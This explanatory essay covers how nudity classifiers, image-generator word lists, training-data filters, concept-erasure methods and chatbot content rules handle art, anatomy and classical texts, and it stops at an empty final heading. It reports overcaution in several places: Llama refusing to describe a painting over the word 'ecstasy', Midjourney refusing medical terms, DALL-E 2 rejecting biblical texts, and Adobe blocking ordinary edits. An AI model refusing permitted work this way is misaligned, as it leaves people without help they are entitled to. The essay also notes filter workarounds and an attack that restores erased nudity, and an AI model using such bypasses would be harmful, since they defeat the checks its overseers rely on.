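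With ten descriptions, the method's recall (the share of pictures it classified correctly) was 84.7 percent for the censored works, 97.9 percent for the WikiArt nudes and 82.8 percent for the pornography. It wrongly flagged about 22 censored works and 67 WikiArt nudes, far fewer than any of the three original programs did. But it missed about 523 pornographic pictures, four times as many as NudeNet did. A platform more concerned about pornography than about complaints from museums might still prefer NudeNet.

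None of the pornography that CLIP missed showed intercourse, and most of it showed women in refined poses and elegant lighting. The method seems to rely partly on how polished an image looks. That would let professional pornography through, and might count against artists who deliberately use harsh flash and unflattering poses.

The researchers call the method "multi-modal" because it combines pictures and text, but the text is the same ten descriptions for every picture. CLIP never receives the work's title, the caption, the name of the account or the place where the picture appears, so it maps a photograph to the same point whether the Centre Pompidou or a pornographic site posts it. The improvement on the censored works therefore came from the pictures alone. This undercuts the researchers' conclusion that the failed retraining had shown the limits of visual information. At least part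 of the problem was what the older networks had learned.

One advantage of this method over the others is that people can read and change its categories. The researchers suggest asking art experts which features matter, such as pose or lighting, and writing descriptions for them. They call the method a proof of concept. They chose its ten phrases from their own knowledge of the field and tested only those, so nobody knows how much the results depend on the wording.

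### Is every nude in a museum safe?

The experiment's false positive rates all depend on counting every artwork as safe, though artists sometimes do paint sexual acts or set out to arouse. Suppose 5 percent of the WikiArt set, or about 159 pictures, were sexual content, and each program had correctly flagged all of them. OpenNSFW2 would still have wrongly flagged 977 of the other 3,014 pictures, or 32.4 percent. NudeNet's wrongful flags would drop from 254 to 95, and its rate from 8.0 to 3.2 percent. So the finding that OpenNSFW2 overblocks art is solid, but the lower rates could be double the true figures or more. Having several people label the pictures independently would settle this, and the researchers propose a human benchmark of this kind.

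A bigger difficulty is that "safe" depends on whose rules apply. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests AI models on a policy that forbids even non-sexual nudity, "including artistic, photographic, or editorial nudity". Every WikiArt nude violates this policy, so Private Detector, which flagged 7.4 percent of them, would have missed the rest. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a museum policy that allows nudity in oil paintings and sculptures, so leaving a nude oil painting unflagged would be correct under that policy.

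This affects the censored works most. Meta's rule forbids nude photographs even when they are art, and Instagram made more of the removals in the set than any other platform. Some of the photographs must therefore have broken the rule.

### Can public models stand in for Instagram's?

The censored works provide a rough check on whether the public classifiers behave like the platforms' own. Platforms had removed all 143 works, but OpenNSFW2, the strictest of the three public classifiers, flagged fewer than half. Either the public classifiers are more lenient than the platforms', or something other than a classifier caused many of the removals.

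Hostile users probably reported some of the pictures, as several of the artists interviewed about removals suspected, and human reviewers probably applied the rule against photographs. The platforms may also have improved their software since the earliest removals in 2016. A museum therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how likely Instagram is to remove its next post. The experiment does show that several independently trained programs share certain weaknesses, so the platforms' own programs plausibly have them too.

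Tests of commercial systems from 2026 point to the same weakness. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) gave image editors safe and unsafe pictures in several categories, with instructions to change them. In the sexual category, where a nude painting would fall, the GPT editor accepted only 60.4 percent of the safe pictures and 14.8 percent of the unsafe ones, while Gemini accepted 65.2 and 24.4 percent. The pictures weren't specifically art, and an editor is more cautious than a feed because it produces a new picture. In the hate category, the editors barely distinguished safe pictures from unsafe ones. The study suggests that they did better on sexual pictures because developers have been building nudity classifiers for over a decade.

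### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 percentages describe older programs. Yahoo released the model behind OpenNSFW2 in 2016, and Bumble published Private Detector in 2022. Researchers still use such programs. *KidsNanny* (2026) compares its filter with NudeNet, among others, and *MONET* (2026) uses Bumble's detector to clean a collection of 121 million pictures for training image generators.

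*MONET* also divides the scores from Bumble's detector into five bands. Most pictures in the middle band were only mildly unsafe or even safe, and the nudity in it was typically in sculptures and paintings. With a lower threshold, Bumble could catch more of the pornography that its detector missed in 2024, but it would also start removing statues.

The collection's developers deliberately accepted this kind of loss. They ran three detectors and removed any picture that at least one of them flagged, 1.19 million in all. One detector, Falcon, rejected many pictures that were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe at all. Combining detectors this way reduces misses but increases false positives. Under the same rule, the three programs in the 2024 experiment would have flagged 1,252 of the 3,173 WikiArt nudes, or 39 percent, since only 1,921 passed all three.

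Newer vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words, can often say what a painting shows, but the text can also mislead them. *Speaking images* (2025) used Meta's Llama model to write descriptions of artworks. Llama refused to describe a painting of Saint Francis in ecstasy because "ecstasy" is also the name of a drug, and suggested using the Italian title instead. Another refusal mentioned child sexual exploitation, and the researchers never found out what in the picture or its title had caused it. They argue that the safety software ignored the artistic and historical purpose of their request.

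Recognizing a work of art doesn't guarantee that a model will allow it, either. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), a model checked a generated image against a safety policy. The model correctly described a white statue of a nude woman but still marked it as a violation because its breasts and buttocks were visible.

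## Early image generators: banned words and training without nudes

Nudity classifiers score finished pictures, but image generators introduced in 2022 also used two methods that work earlier. Midjourney and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's generator at the time, refused requests that contained certain words. Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion models, removed most nudes from a new model's training pictures. The large services have since replaced plain word lists with software that checks the whole request. Developers still filter training data, and researchers have developed ways to remove nudity from a model after training.

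### Midjourney's word list

Users worked out Midjourney's list by trial and error. In early 2023 Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, asked for a fun picture of a placenta as a present for a friend who studies the organ, and Midjourney refused. Rockwell then tried other terms, and the writer of The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* found more:

| Refused | Accepted |
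|---|---|
| placenta, cervix, fallopian tubes, vulva, urethra, sperm | liver, kidney |
| speculum | stethoscope |
| gynecological exam | gynaecological exam |

Midjourney aimed for the equivalent of a PG-13 film, and its rules forbade "nudity, sexual organs, fixation on naked breasts". A labeled diagram of the vulva arguably broke that rule, but a picture of a placenta or a speculum didn't, so refusing those was overblocking. DALL-E 2's refusal to draw abortion pills in the style of Matisse was a similar error.

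The list hid a real fault in the model. When Rockwell got past it with the British spelling, Midjourney produced nudity and injuries that had nothing to do with medical treatment. The article's writer tried the same phrase and got a naked woman screaming on an examination table with a slash across her throat. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, suspected that the training data held a lot of pornography and little ordinary material about reproduction. Refusing the prompt was better than showing users that picture. But Howe said the companies had chosen the cheapest remedy, which left the model unchanged and produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

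### The Massacre of the Innocents

Word lists also caught subjects from the Bible. In *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words*, the art historian Zweig (2025) describes typing "Massacre of the Innocents" into the image service NightCafe. This is the usual title for pictures of King Herod's soldiers killing the infants of Bethlehem, which artists painted for centuries. NightCafe replied that the prompt contained prohibited words. Zweig doesn't identify the word, but it was probably "massacre". NightCafe was running Stable Diffusion 1.5, which anyone could run at home without a word list, so the refusal came from the service, not the model.

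DALL-E 2 rejected a gentler subject, a short description of a biblical painting written by the poet Prudentius around the year 400. In it, the wise men bring gifts to the infant Christ "on the virgin's breast". Zweig changed the words one at a time to find the problem. Writing "the virgin Mary" didn't help, and neither did replacing "breast" with "lap". DALL-E 2 accepted the text only after Zweig had also cut "womb" and reduced "the virgin" to "Mary". The filter behaved like a list of banned words, but it may have been more complicated, since OpenAI's message mentioned only its content policy.

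Whether DALL-E 2 drew a scene could depend on the wording of the prompt. It drew the crucifixion when Zweig typed "the crucifixion", but refused a longer prompt that used violent words for the same scene, describing a man nailed to a cross with pierced wrists and a wound in his side.

### Why a list can't separate these cases

A word filter checks a request for banned words and ignores how the words fit together. If "breast" is on the list, the software blocks a passage from Prudentius and a drawing for a cancer leaflet along with a request for pornography, and removing the word lets all three through. A company can adjust a classifier's threshold in small steps, but it can only add words to a list or delete them. Someone can also request a nude without using any suspicious word, for example by asking for a woman stepping out of the bath wearing only earrings.

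Software that processes the whole sentence can distinguish Prudentius from pornography, because the wise men and the myrrh make the subject clear. The Massacre of the Innocents is harder, because Rubens painted it with naked babies, and a photorealistic version of the same scene would be among the worst things a generator could make. A company could reasonably refuse that version and still allow one in the manner of Rubens, but it would have to consider the requested style as well as the subject. The software also can't determine from the sentence who is asking or what they will do with the picture.

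David Holz, Midjourney's founder, told The Intercept in 2023 that the company was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter" and wouldn't rely on banned words. Other services also moved away from relying on banned words, and some, such as ChatGPT's image generator, now run several checks in a row.

### Complaints from individual users

Refusals continued after the systems got better at reading requests, although the evidence consists of unverified individual reports. One visual artist reported that Midjourney refused to describe a picture of the plaque that NASA sent into space on Pioneer 10 in 1972, which has a line drawing of a nude man and woman to show any extraterrestrials what humans look like. A list of banned words probably didn't cause this refusal, because the artist supplied a picture and asked for words. The same artist said that Midjourney used to draw a female Olympic thrower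 in a tracksuit, but had corrected this within a year.

The other complaints concern Adobe, whose Photoshop can extend or replace part of a photograph with generated material. In *Nudity and other issues which appear to violate Adobe Generative AI Guidelines* (2022), a thread on Adobe's user forum with 184 replies, the photographer Steven Williams objected that Adobe's restrictions got in the way of editing the backgrounds of classic nudes. Like one of the artists interviewed about Instagram, Williams suggested verifying professional artists. In early 2025 another user complained that the filter stopped edits to family vacation photos, and to feet and hands. A third listed the *Birth of Venus* and *David* among the works that Adobe's guidelines would rule out, based on reading the guidelines rather than on a test.

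A forum thread about blocked edits can't show how often Adobe's filter makes mistakes, because people with no trouble rarely post there. One forum regular reminded the others that people use nude images for bullying, but extending the studio wall behind a nude adds nothing sexual to the picture. One user often got a blocked edit through by changing the shape of the selected area, which suggests that the filter's decision depends partly on what the selection includes.

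### Why Stability AI took the nudes out

A company can enforce word lists and output filters only while it controls the computers that run its model. Stability AI gave up that control in August 2022, when it published Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a good graphics card could then run the model at home.

The first version came with a separate program, the Safety Checker. According to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, it tests finished images against a fixed list of unsafe concepts, which the developers deliberately hid. A home user can switch the checker off. This is the best argument for removing nudity from the model itself, because switching off a filter can't restore what the model never learned.

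Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, had a more specific reason. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that he told users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." An image generator can combine things it learned from different pictures, so one trained on clothed children and nude adults may be able to draw a nude child even if no such picture was in its training data. Mostaque concluded that either the children or the nudes had to go. Either choice is a loss for anyone interested in older European art, since removing children would exclude the Madonna and Child, and removing nudes, as Stability AI did, would exclude Venus.

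### The threshold in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, on part of LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. LAION's classifier had given the pictures a "punsafe" score, an estimate of the probability that a picture is unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1, so Stability AI discarded any picture rated more than about 10 percent likely to be pornographic. It also required a minimum score for attractiveness. The card in the company's own repository on Hugging Face described the 0.1 threshold as "conservative".

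By the formula from the first section, this strict threshold of 0.1 is right if keeping an unsafe picture does nine times as much harm as losing a harmless one. The score only roughly estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe, and Stability AI didn't explain the choice this way.

Stability AI soon found that its filter had also removed many harmless pictures. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made good pictures of people harder to generate. Many of the missing people were probably women. A later audit by Leu and colleagues found that a LAION classifier wrongly flagged women far more often than men. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's filtered DALL-E 2 model had already drawn women less often, and the company suspected this was because pictures of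 women were more likely to look sexualized.

Users accused Stability AI of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Some complaints weren't about nudity. Version 2.0 was also worse at imitating some popular artists and drawing celebrities, which Mostaque blamed on its new text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. Because Stability AI introduced the filter and the new encoder together, nobody outside the company could tell how much the filter alone had worsened the model's drawings of bodies.

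Version 2.1 followed within weeks. Its model card lists 55,000 further training steps at the old threshold, then 155,000 at 0.98. By the same formula, 0.98 is right if losing a harmless picture does 49 times as much harm as keeping an unsafe one. Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives. It promised "improved anatomy and hands" and showed sample pictures, but gave no measurements.

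The looser filter also let some nudity back in. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found that version 2.1 still drew nudes in response to I2P, a standard set of prompts for testing whether generators produce inappropriate images. The study concluded that filtering the training data isn't enough, but the last stage of training used the looser threshold of 0.98, so the result provides little evidence about the strict filter. Users complained about bodies again in June 2024, when Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew mangled women lying on grass, and they again blamed the removal of nudes.

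### A controlled test of filtered training data

Stable Diffusion's versions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the filter. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the training pictures. A classifier had marked 1.2 percent of their full collection of 7.94 million pictures as unsafe, in categories that included nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons. They removed those pictures for one model and added extra copies of them for others. Each model generated 10,000 images, nine tenths of them from prompts written to provoke unsafe results.

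With no unsafe pictures in the training collection, 16.6 percent of the generated images were unsafe. That share rose to 20.6 percent when unsafe pictures made up their original 1.2 percent of the collection, and to 26.4 percent when they made up 9.6 percent. The increase was strongest for nudity and sexual content, which makes sense because a model has to learn what a naked body looks like. Ordinary prompts produced unsafe images only about 1 percent of the time, whatever the model had trained on.

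Filtering made no measurable difference to the general quality of the pictures. This result may differ from Stability AI's because Friedrich and colleagues removed only about one picture in 80, while Stability AI removed enough to make people noticeably scarce. The quality tests also used captions of everyday scenes, where clothing would usually hide a badly drawn torso. The experiment therefore suggests that a precise filter can preserve the quality of ordinary pictures, but it doesn't show that the resulting model can still draw an anatomy plate.

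Two other results show the limits of filtering. Even when the researchers removed every training picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6 percent of the images the model generated were unsafe, probably because it combined harmless elements into something unsafe. And when they trained the cleanest model further on a small set of safe, attractive pictures, the unsafe share of its output rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. They still favor filtering for open models, because users can remove any defense that runs alongside the weights.

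Stability AI still works this way. In Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, it promises "robust filters on training data" for the versions it develops alone.

### Removing nudity from a trained model

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers developed "concept erasure", which changes an existing model so that it no longer draws a chosen thing. ESD, an influential method from 2023, makes use of how diffusion models generate images. They start with random noise and, at each step, predict which part of the current image is noise and remove a little of it. The prompt influences the prediction.

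1. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt "nudity" (*N*) and once with an empty prompt (*E*). The difference, *N* − *E*, is the direction in which the word pulls the picture.
3. When the second copy receives the prompt "nudity", ESD trains it to predict *E* − *η* × (*N* − *E*), where *η* sets the strength of the erasure.

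If *E* is 0.2 and *N* is 0.5 at some point in the image, and *η* is 1, the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The word "nudity" now pushes the picture away from nudity.

Other methods change the text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* defines nudity by nine terms, including "bare", "exposed" and "stripped". Here a word list is used to define what to remove from the model, rather than to ban words from prompts. "Bare" and "exposed" also describe winter trees and brick walls, so an edit aimed at these words could affect more than nudes.

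### Counting armpits

Researchers usually measure success by running NudeNet on the erased model's pictures and counting the body parts it finds. The list of parts goes well beyond nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts feet, armpits, bellies and male chests as well as genitals. A picture of Christ in a loincloth, taken down from the cross, could add four body parts to such a count.

*ScaleErasure* (2026) publishes the full count for one image generator on the I2P prompts, which makes it possible to separate nudity from the rest. UCE is an older erasure method, and ScaleErasure is the new one:

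| Body part detected | Unmodified model | With UCE | With ScaleErasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits | 485 | 104 | 98 |
| Bellies | 195 | 162 | 18 |
| Feet and male chests | 59 | 35 | 20 |
| Female breasts, buttocks, genitals, anus | 303 | 345 | 46 |
| Total | 1,042 | 646 | 182 |

UCE cut the total nudity count by 38 percent, mainly by reducing the number of armpits. But the count of body parts that most people would call nudity rose from 303 to 345. ScaleErasure did well by either measure.

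NudeNet also produces false positives. *VisualErase* (October 2026) describes a test in which NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images, although a stricter check found no recognizable explicit anatomy in any of them. Armor, puppets, blurred patches and men's torsos all triggered it. It also misses nudity in paintings, including most of the WikiArt nudes in the 2024 experiment. If NudeNet detects nudity in a generated Venus, the score counts the image as a failure, just as it would for pornography.

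The test prompts add to the problem. One of the nudity prompts in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) asks for the Greek god Apollo, with curly hair, in the style of Edward Hopper, but doesn't mention nudity. A model that showed Apollo nude, as most sculptors did, would fail the test.

Some researchers now use a vision-language model as the judge, which does better with armor and puppets. But it can still reject a nude Venus if its instructions forbid nudity. The judge that marked a white marble-like statue as a violation gave it 1 out of 5 for safety. Its instructions reserved that score for the most severe material, including child abuse images, and made no exception for art.

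### What erasure damages

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, tested how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still draw people after various methods had been used to erase nudity from it. They gave it prompts containing the word "person" and had CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, choose the best description of each picture from "person" and 80 unrelated words. CLIP chose "person" for 97 percent of the original model's pictures. The figure stayed above 75 percent with most erasure methods, but fell to 36 percent with AdvUnlearn and 11 percent with STEREO. After STEREO, the model still drew figures, but they were barely recognizable.

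The scores depend on the model used for matching. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, the original image generator's score dropped to 47 percent and AdvUnlearn scored highest, at 80 percent. This contradicts their statement that the order stayed the same. Their human annotators largely agreed with CLIP, so the damage is probably real, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

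Kim and colleagues also offer a method that avoids most of the damage. It collects harmless words that often go with nudity, such as "person", and trains the model to treat them as it did before. The method scored 94 percent, but it deliberately leaves out words too close to nudity, such as "body". They did not test whether the model could still draw a life study or a diagram of the pelvis.

Erasure also protects less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues used an attack that teaches the erased model a new word for nudity from a few pictures. It brought nudity back in 53 percent of images from a model treated with ESD, compared with 57 percent for the untreated model and 11 percent for a model treated with their own method. Mostaque had conceded in 2022 that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it, and presented this as a benefit because users could adapt the model to their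 needs. A museum could teach a filtered model its own collection of nudes this way, and a pornographer could teach it pornography. Erasure mainly stops people who won't make that effort, including many casual abusers and students who just want a picture of Venus.

Recent work has moved toward suppressing nudity while the image forms. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, compare each patch of the unfinished image with stored patches of nude bodies. Where they match, the software weakens the influence of the prompt and adds noise. On 854 sexual prompts, this cut the number of images that NudeNet flagged from 207 to 40, and pictures from everyday captions were as good as before. Because the method doesn't change the weights, a home user can leave it out, so it lacks the main advantage of removing nudity from the weights.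 Yang and colleagues recommend it for clearly forbidden content, but for medical, educational and artistic images they want either a check that considers context or review by a person.

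## Written rules for chatbots: erotica, anatomy and old texts

Unlike a list of banned words, a chatbot can consider why someone makes a request if the user gives a reason, because it processes the whole conversation. Some companies have written rules for how it should do this. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT are in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The version published on October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) has three rules that matter for nudes, anatomy and old books.

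OpenAI has revised the document several times since, most recently on October 29, 2026. It doesn't mention any change to the rule on erotica in its notes on the revisions, which appear in *Model Release Notes* and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, although in the latest note it says it adjusted "some behavioral defaults". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and finds them "philosophically and practically similar". The three rules probably still apply, but their wording may have changed.

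### Root rules and system rules

Every instruction in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a "root" rule in a conversation. OpenAI can change a "system" rule for a particular product or age group, but users and developers (companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can't. There are three weaker levels, and a user can override an instruction at the weakest without mentioning it. For example, asking for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

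| Subject | Level | Rule in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Root | Never, even in a translation of the user's own text |
| Erotica | System | No, except in contexts such as science, history, news and art |
| Translating or editing text that the user supplies | Root | Yes, even if the text is erotic, unless it sexualizes minors |

The rule on minors has one narrow exception. The model may discuss the subject in "non-graphic educational or sex-ed contexts", including someone's account of their own abuse, if it keeps a factual tone.

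The rule on erotica also covers depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex. It makes an exception for "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". The last part is circular because it allows sensitive content wherever sensitive content is appropriate, and it leaves the decision to the model.

OpenAI is more lenient with text that the user supplies because the user already has it. Translating it adds little risk, and many other tools could do the same. But the model may work only on the text provided, not from a title or link, and may not fill in missing parts.

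OpenAI restricts erotica through a system rule, so a publisher of romance novels can't turn it on in a writing tool built on OpenAI's models. The publisher can tell the model what the tool is for, which may count as context.

### Translating Catullus

The Roman poet Catullus, writing in the first century BC, opens his poem 16 by threatening two acquaintances with rape because they thought his love poems showed he was unmanly. Many older English editions cut or softened the line.

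If a student pastes the Latin into ChatGPT and asks for a translation, the rule on supplied text applies, and the model should translate the poem, obscenities included, whether or not it counts as art. The same would be true of a modern pornographic story.

If the student types only "translate Catullus 16", that rule doesn't apply, because the student hasn't supplied the text. The request then falls under the rule on erotica. It should still pass, since the poem is a famous work of literature and is meant to insult rather than arouse. But this now depends on the model's judgment, and a cautious model could refuse. The student can avoid the problem by pasting in the poem's fourteen lines.

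The limit on titles makes sense for other material covered by the same rule, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the user may not have the document that a title refers to. It has very little benefit for a poem that anyone can find in a library.

Poem 56 is much harder, because it is a joke about the sexual assault of a boy. The root rule on minors applies to translations and has no exception for ancient texts. Read literally, it requires the model to refuse to translate the poem, though the model could explain in general terms what it is about. Historians of crime face a similar problem with court records. The published trials of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, include children's testimony in eighteenth-century rape cases. A historian who asks for a transcription might be refused if the model treats the testimony as sexual content, a term that OpenAI doesn't define.

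An absolute rule is still defensible here, because if old documents were exempt, people who wanted such material could present their requests as scholarship, and the model couldn't check. A classicist who is refused can translate the poem's seven lines with a dictionary, but a historian with thousands of pages of handwritten testimony loses more, because nobody can do that work quickly by hand.

The ban on filling in missing parts also affects editors of ancient poems, which often survive on torn papyrus. Editors routinely suggest words for the gaps, but if the poem is erotic, the rule on supplied text stops a model from doing so unless the exception for history applies. OpenAI also writes that "there is no 'good cause' exception" to its policies on such content, and that models shouldn't supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate. This is compatible with the exception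 for history if a historical context means that the material was never disallowed. A model that gave more weight to the "good cause" passage would refuse the editor.

### Explaining a genital examination

If a medical student asks how to carry out a pelvic examination, including how to insert the speculum and feel for the uterus, the answer isn't erotica because it isn't meant to arouse. It therefore doesn't need the exception for science. OpenAI gives a similar example, a blunt question about what happens during intercourse. The model should explain the biology, and refusing on the grounds that it can't generate "erotic content" violates OpenAI's rules. Under Midjourney's word list, the word "speculum" alone was enough for a refusal.

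Pediatrics is a little less clear. Students have to learn how to check a baby for undescended testicles. A clinical description of this isn't sexual content, so the rule on minors shouldn't affect it. But a model that wrongly classified it as sexual would have to keep the answer "non-graphic", which would make it too vague to teach a student how to do the examination.

Developers can give the model some of the missing context. On November 24, 2026, according to Releasebot, OpenAI began offering developers versions of its models configured for healthcare. A medical school that builds its app on one of these establishes that the questions are medical, so its students shouldn't have to explain why they are asking.

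### Writing an arousing story set in a museum

OpenAI's closest example to erotica set in a museum is a request for a "steamy" story about two people having sex on a train. The model should decline to write anything explicit and offer a version that is suggestive but not graphic. The same would apply to a story about two conservators having sex in a museum, because the setting doesn't give the request an artistic purpose.

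The harder question is what would. Fiction is an art, so if every story counted as an artistic context, the rule would allow nearly all written erotica. OpenAI must mean something narrower, but it doesn't define it. There are at least three ways to do so, and each has problems:

- **Quality.** The model would have to judge the story before writing it, and the quality would depend mostly on the model.
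- **Purpose.** This is close to Levinson's test for pornography. A user who asks for an "arousing" story has stated the purpose. Another user can ask for the same scene as a chapter of a literary novel, so the result depends on who knows what to type.
- **The work as a whole.** American courts use this test for obscenity. A novelist could paste in 200 pages and ask for one explicit scene, and the model could see that the book is about other things. But anyone can paste in 200 pages of somebody else's novel.

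The third is the best of these because it at least relies on evidence the model has. But it works badly for short pieces and for writers who start with the difficult scene. Molly Bloom's monologue, the sexually frank last chapter of *Ulysses*, would look very different to a model that didn't have the other seventeen chapters.

The model also can't easily investigate a user's purpose. In its rule on illegal activities, OpenAI tells models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If models treat novelists the same way, they have only the context the writer volunteers.

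Refusing the museum story is harder to justify than removing a nude photograph from Instagram. Meta's concerns about consent and age don't apply to invented characters, who can't be harmed by publication and whose ages the writer chooses. Stories about real people are different, and OpenAI says it would keep "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn even if it allowed erotica. The other reasons for refusing are that the reader may be a child or may become too attached to the chatbot, and that the company's reputation may suffer. OpenAI ran into all of these problems when it tried to loosen the rule.

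### The adult mode that never launched

In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told models not to produce inappropriate content, including "erotica, extreme gore, slurs, and unsolicited profanity", Quartz reported. The company was already considering whether to allow such material for users who were old enough.

OpenAI loosened the rules in February 2025. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) justified the new version by citing the freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". The Model Spec had grown to 63 pages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. Sexual content involving minors became the only category that OpenAI prohibited in every circumstance. OpenAI explained that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" since the first version.

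In September of that year, a change to the hierarchy of rules made such a mode easier to introduce. Until then, the top level had the same authority as the system level. OpenAI renamed the top level "root" and placed it above the system level, so that the company could relax the rule on erotica for adults while keeping the rule on minors fixed.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, under the principle "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch in December, then postponed to early 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several reasons:

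- **Training.** OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When they trained on data that included such content, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.
- **Mental health.** OpenAI's advisers warned that users could form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. One said that it could become a "sexy suicide coach". At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.
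- **Money and reputation.** Some investors saw little profit in the feature and a considerable risk to the company's name. Some employees doubted that it fitted OpenAI's mission.
- **Age checks.** OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software, which was wrong about 10 percent of the time in internal tests.

The last reason is probably the strongest. If the software had misjudged teenagers at that rate, 100,000 of every million would have had access to explicit chats. Misjudging adults at the same rate would have locked out 100,000 of every million, but they could have proved their age. The warning about attachment is also serious, but it applies to long, intimate conversations with a chatbot that plays a character, not to an explicit chapter in a novel. OpenAI could have allowed such chapters without allowing those conversations.

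The training problem also affects literature. Incest and bestiality are common in Greek myth, as in the stories of Oedipus and of Pasiphaë and the bull, and a filter that removed both subjects from all output would also remove a good deal of Ovid. To avoid this, OpenAI would have needed a filter that could identify myths or one that exempted history and art.

OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats. In September 2026 there was no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

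### Users under 18

While it was working on the adult mode, OpenAI tightened the rules for teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published that December, introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. The model must refuse sexualized role-play with them and take extra care with "graphic or explicit content". OpenAI also began to estimate users' ages automatically. If it isn't confident about someone's age, it treats that person as under 18 and offers ways to prove otherwise.

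This default makes sense under the threshold formula from the first section if showing a child explicit material does far more harm than inconveniencing an adult. But it also means a 60-year-old classicist may get the version for a 15-year-old until they verify their age.

It isn't clear how the version for teenagers should handle Catullus. The general rules of the Model Spec still apply to teenagers, and one of them requires the model to translate text that the user supplies, but the extra care with explicit content is a reason not to. OpenAI also commits to treating teenagers "like teens", neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults. A sensible reading would be that the model translates the poem and explains the insult without dwelling on it, as Latin classes that read the poem have done for generations.

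On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which tightens limits on explicit sexual content, among other subjects, and helps students work out answers instead of supplying them, as Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. A teenager who pastes in a poem by Catullus may therefore get no translation because the request looks like homework, regardless of the poem's sexual content.

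Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for children, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that promised protections weren't working. In classifier terms, these failures are misses, and they put pressure on OpenAI to be stricter. A test that looks only for misses can't be used to estimate how many harmless questions about puberty or contraception a stricter version would refuse.

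### Google's and Anthropic's rules

Google publishes much shorter guidelines for its Gemini app. They rule out any output that exploits or sexualizes children. As of 2025 they also ruled out pornography and explicit descriptions of sexual acts, but Google said it would take educational, documentary, artistic or scientific uses into account. This is close to OpenAI's rule on erotica, and like OpenAI, Google didn't explain what makes a use artistic.

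Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had stricter written rules. Its usage policy of September 2025 prohibited using its products for sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts, material about fetishes and erotic chats. The clause had no exception for art or education. The policy also prohibited sexualizing minors in fiction and role-play. It isn't strictly comparable to the Model Spec, because it restricts what customers may do, while the Model Spec covers how a model should answer. Still, a classicist who read only Anthropic's clause could reasonably conclude that translating Catullus 16 was prohibited.

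| Request | OpenAI, October 2025 | Google, 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a pasted poem by Catullus | Allowed by a specific rule | Probably allowed as art or education | Unclear, since the clause has no exception for art |
| Explain a pelvic examination | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since it isn't sexually explicit content in the clause's sense |
| Write an arousing story set in a museum | Only a non-explicit version | Not if explicit | Not if explicit |

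The companies agree on the easy case and on the museum story, at least if the story is explicit. They differ most on old texts, where only OpenAI had a specific rule for text the user supplies.

### Do the models refuse what the rules allow?

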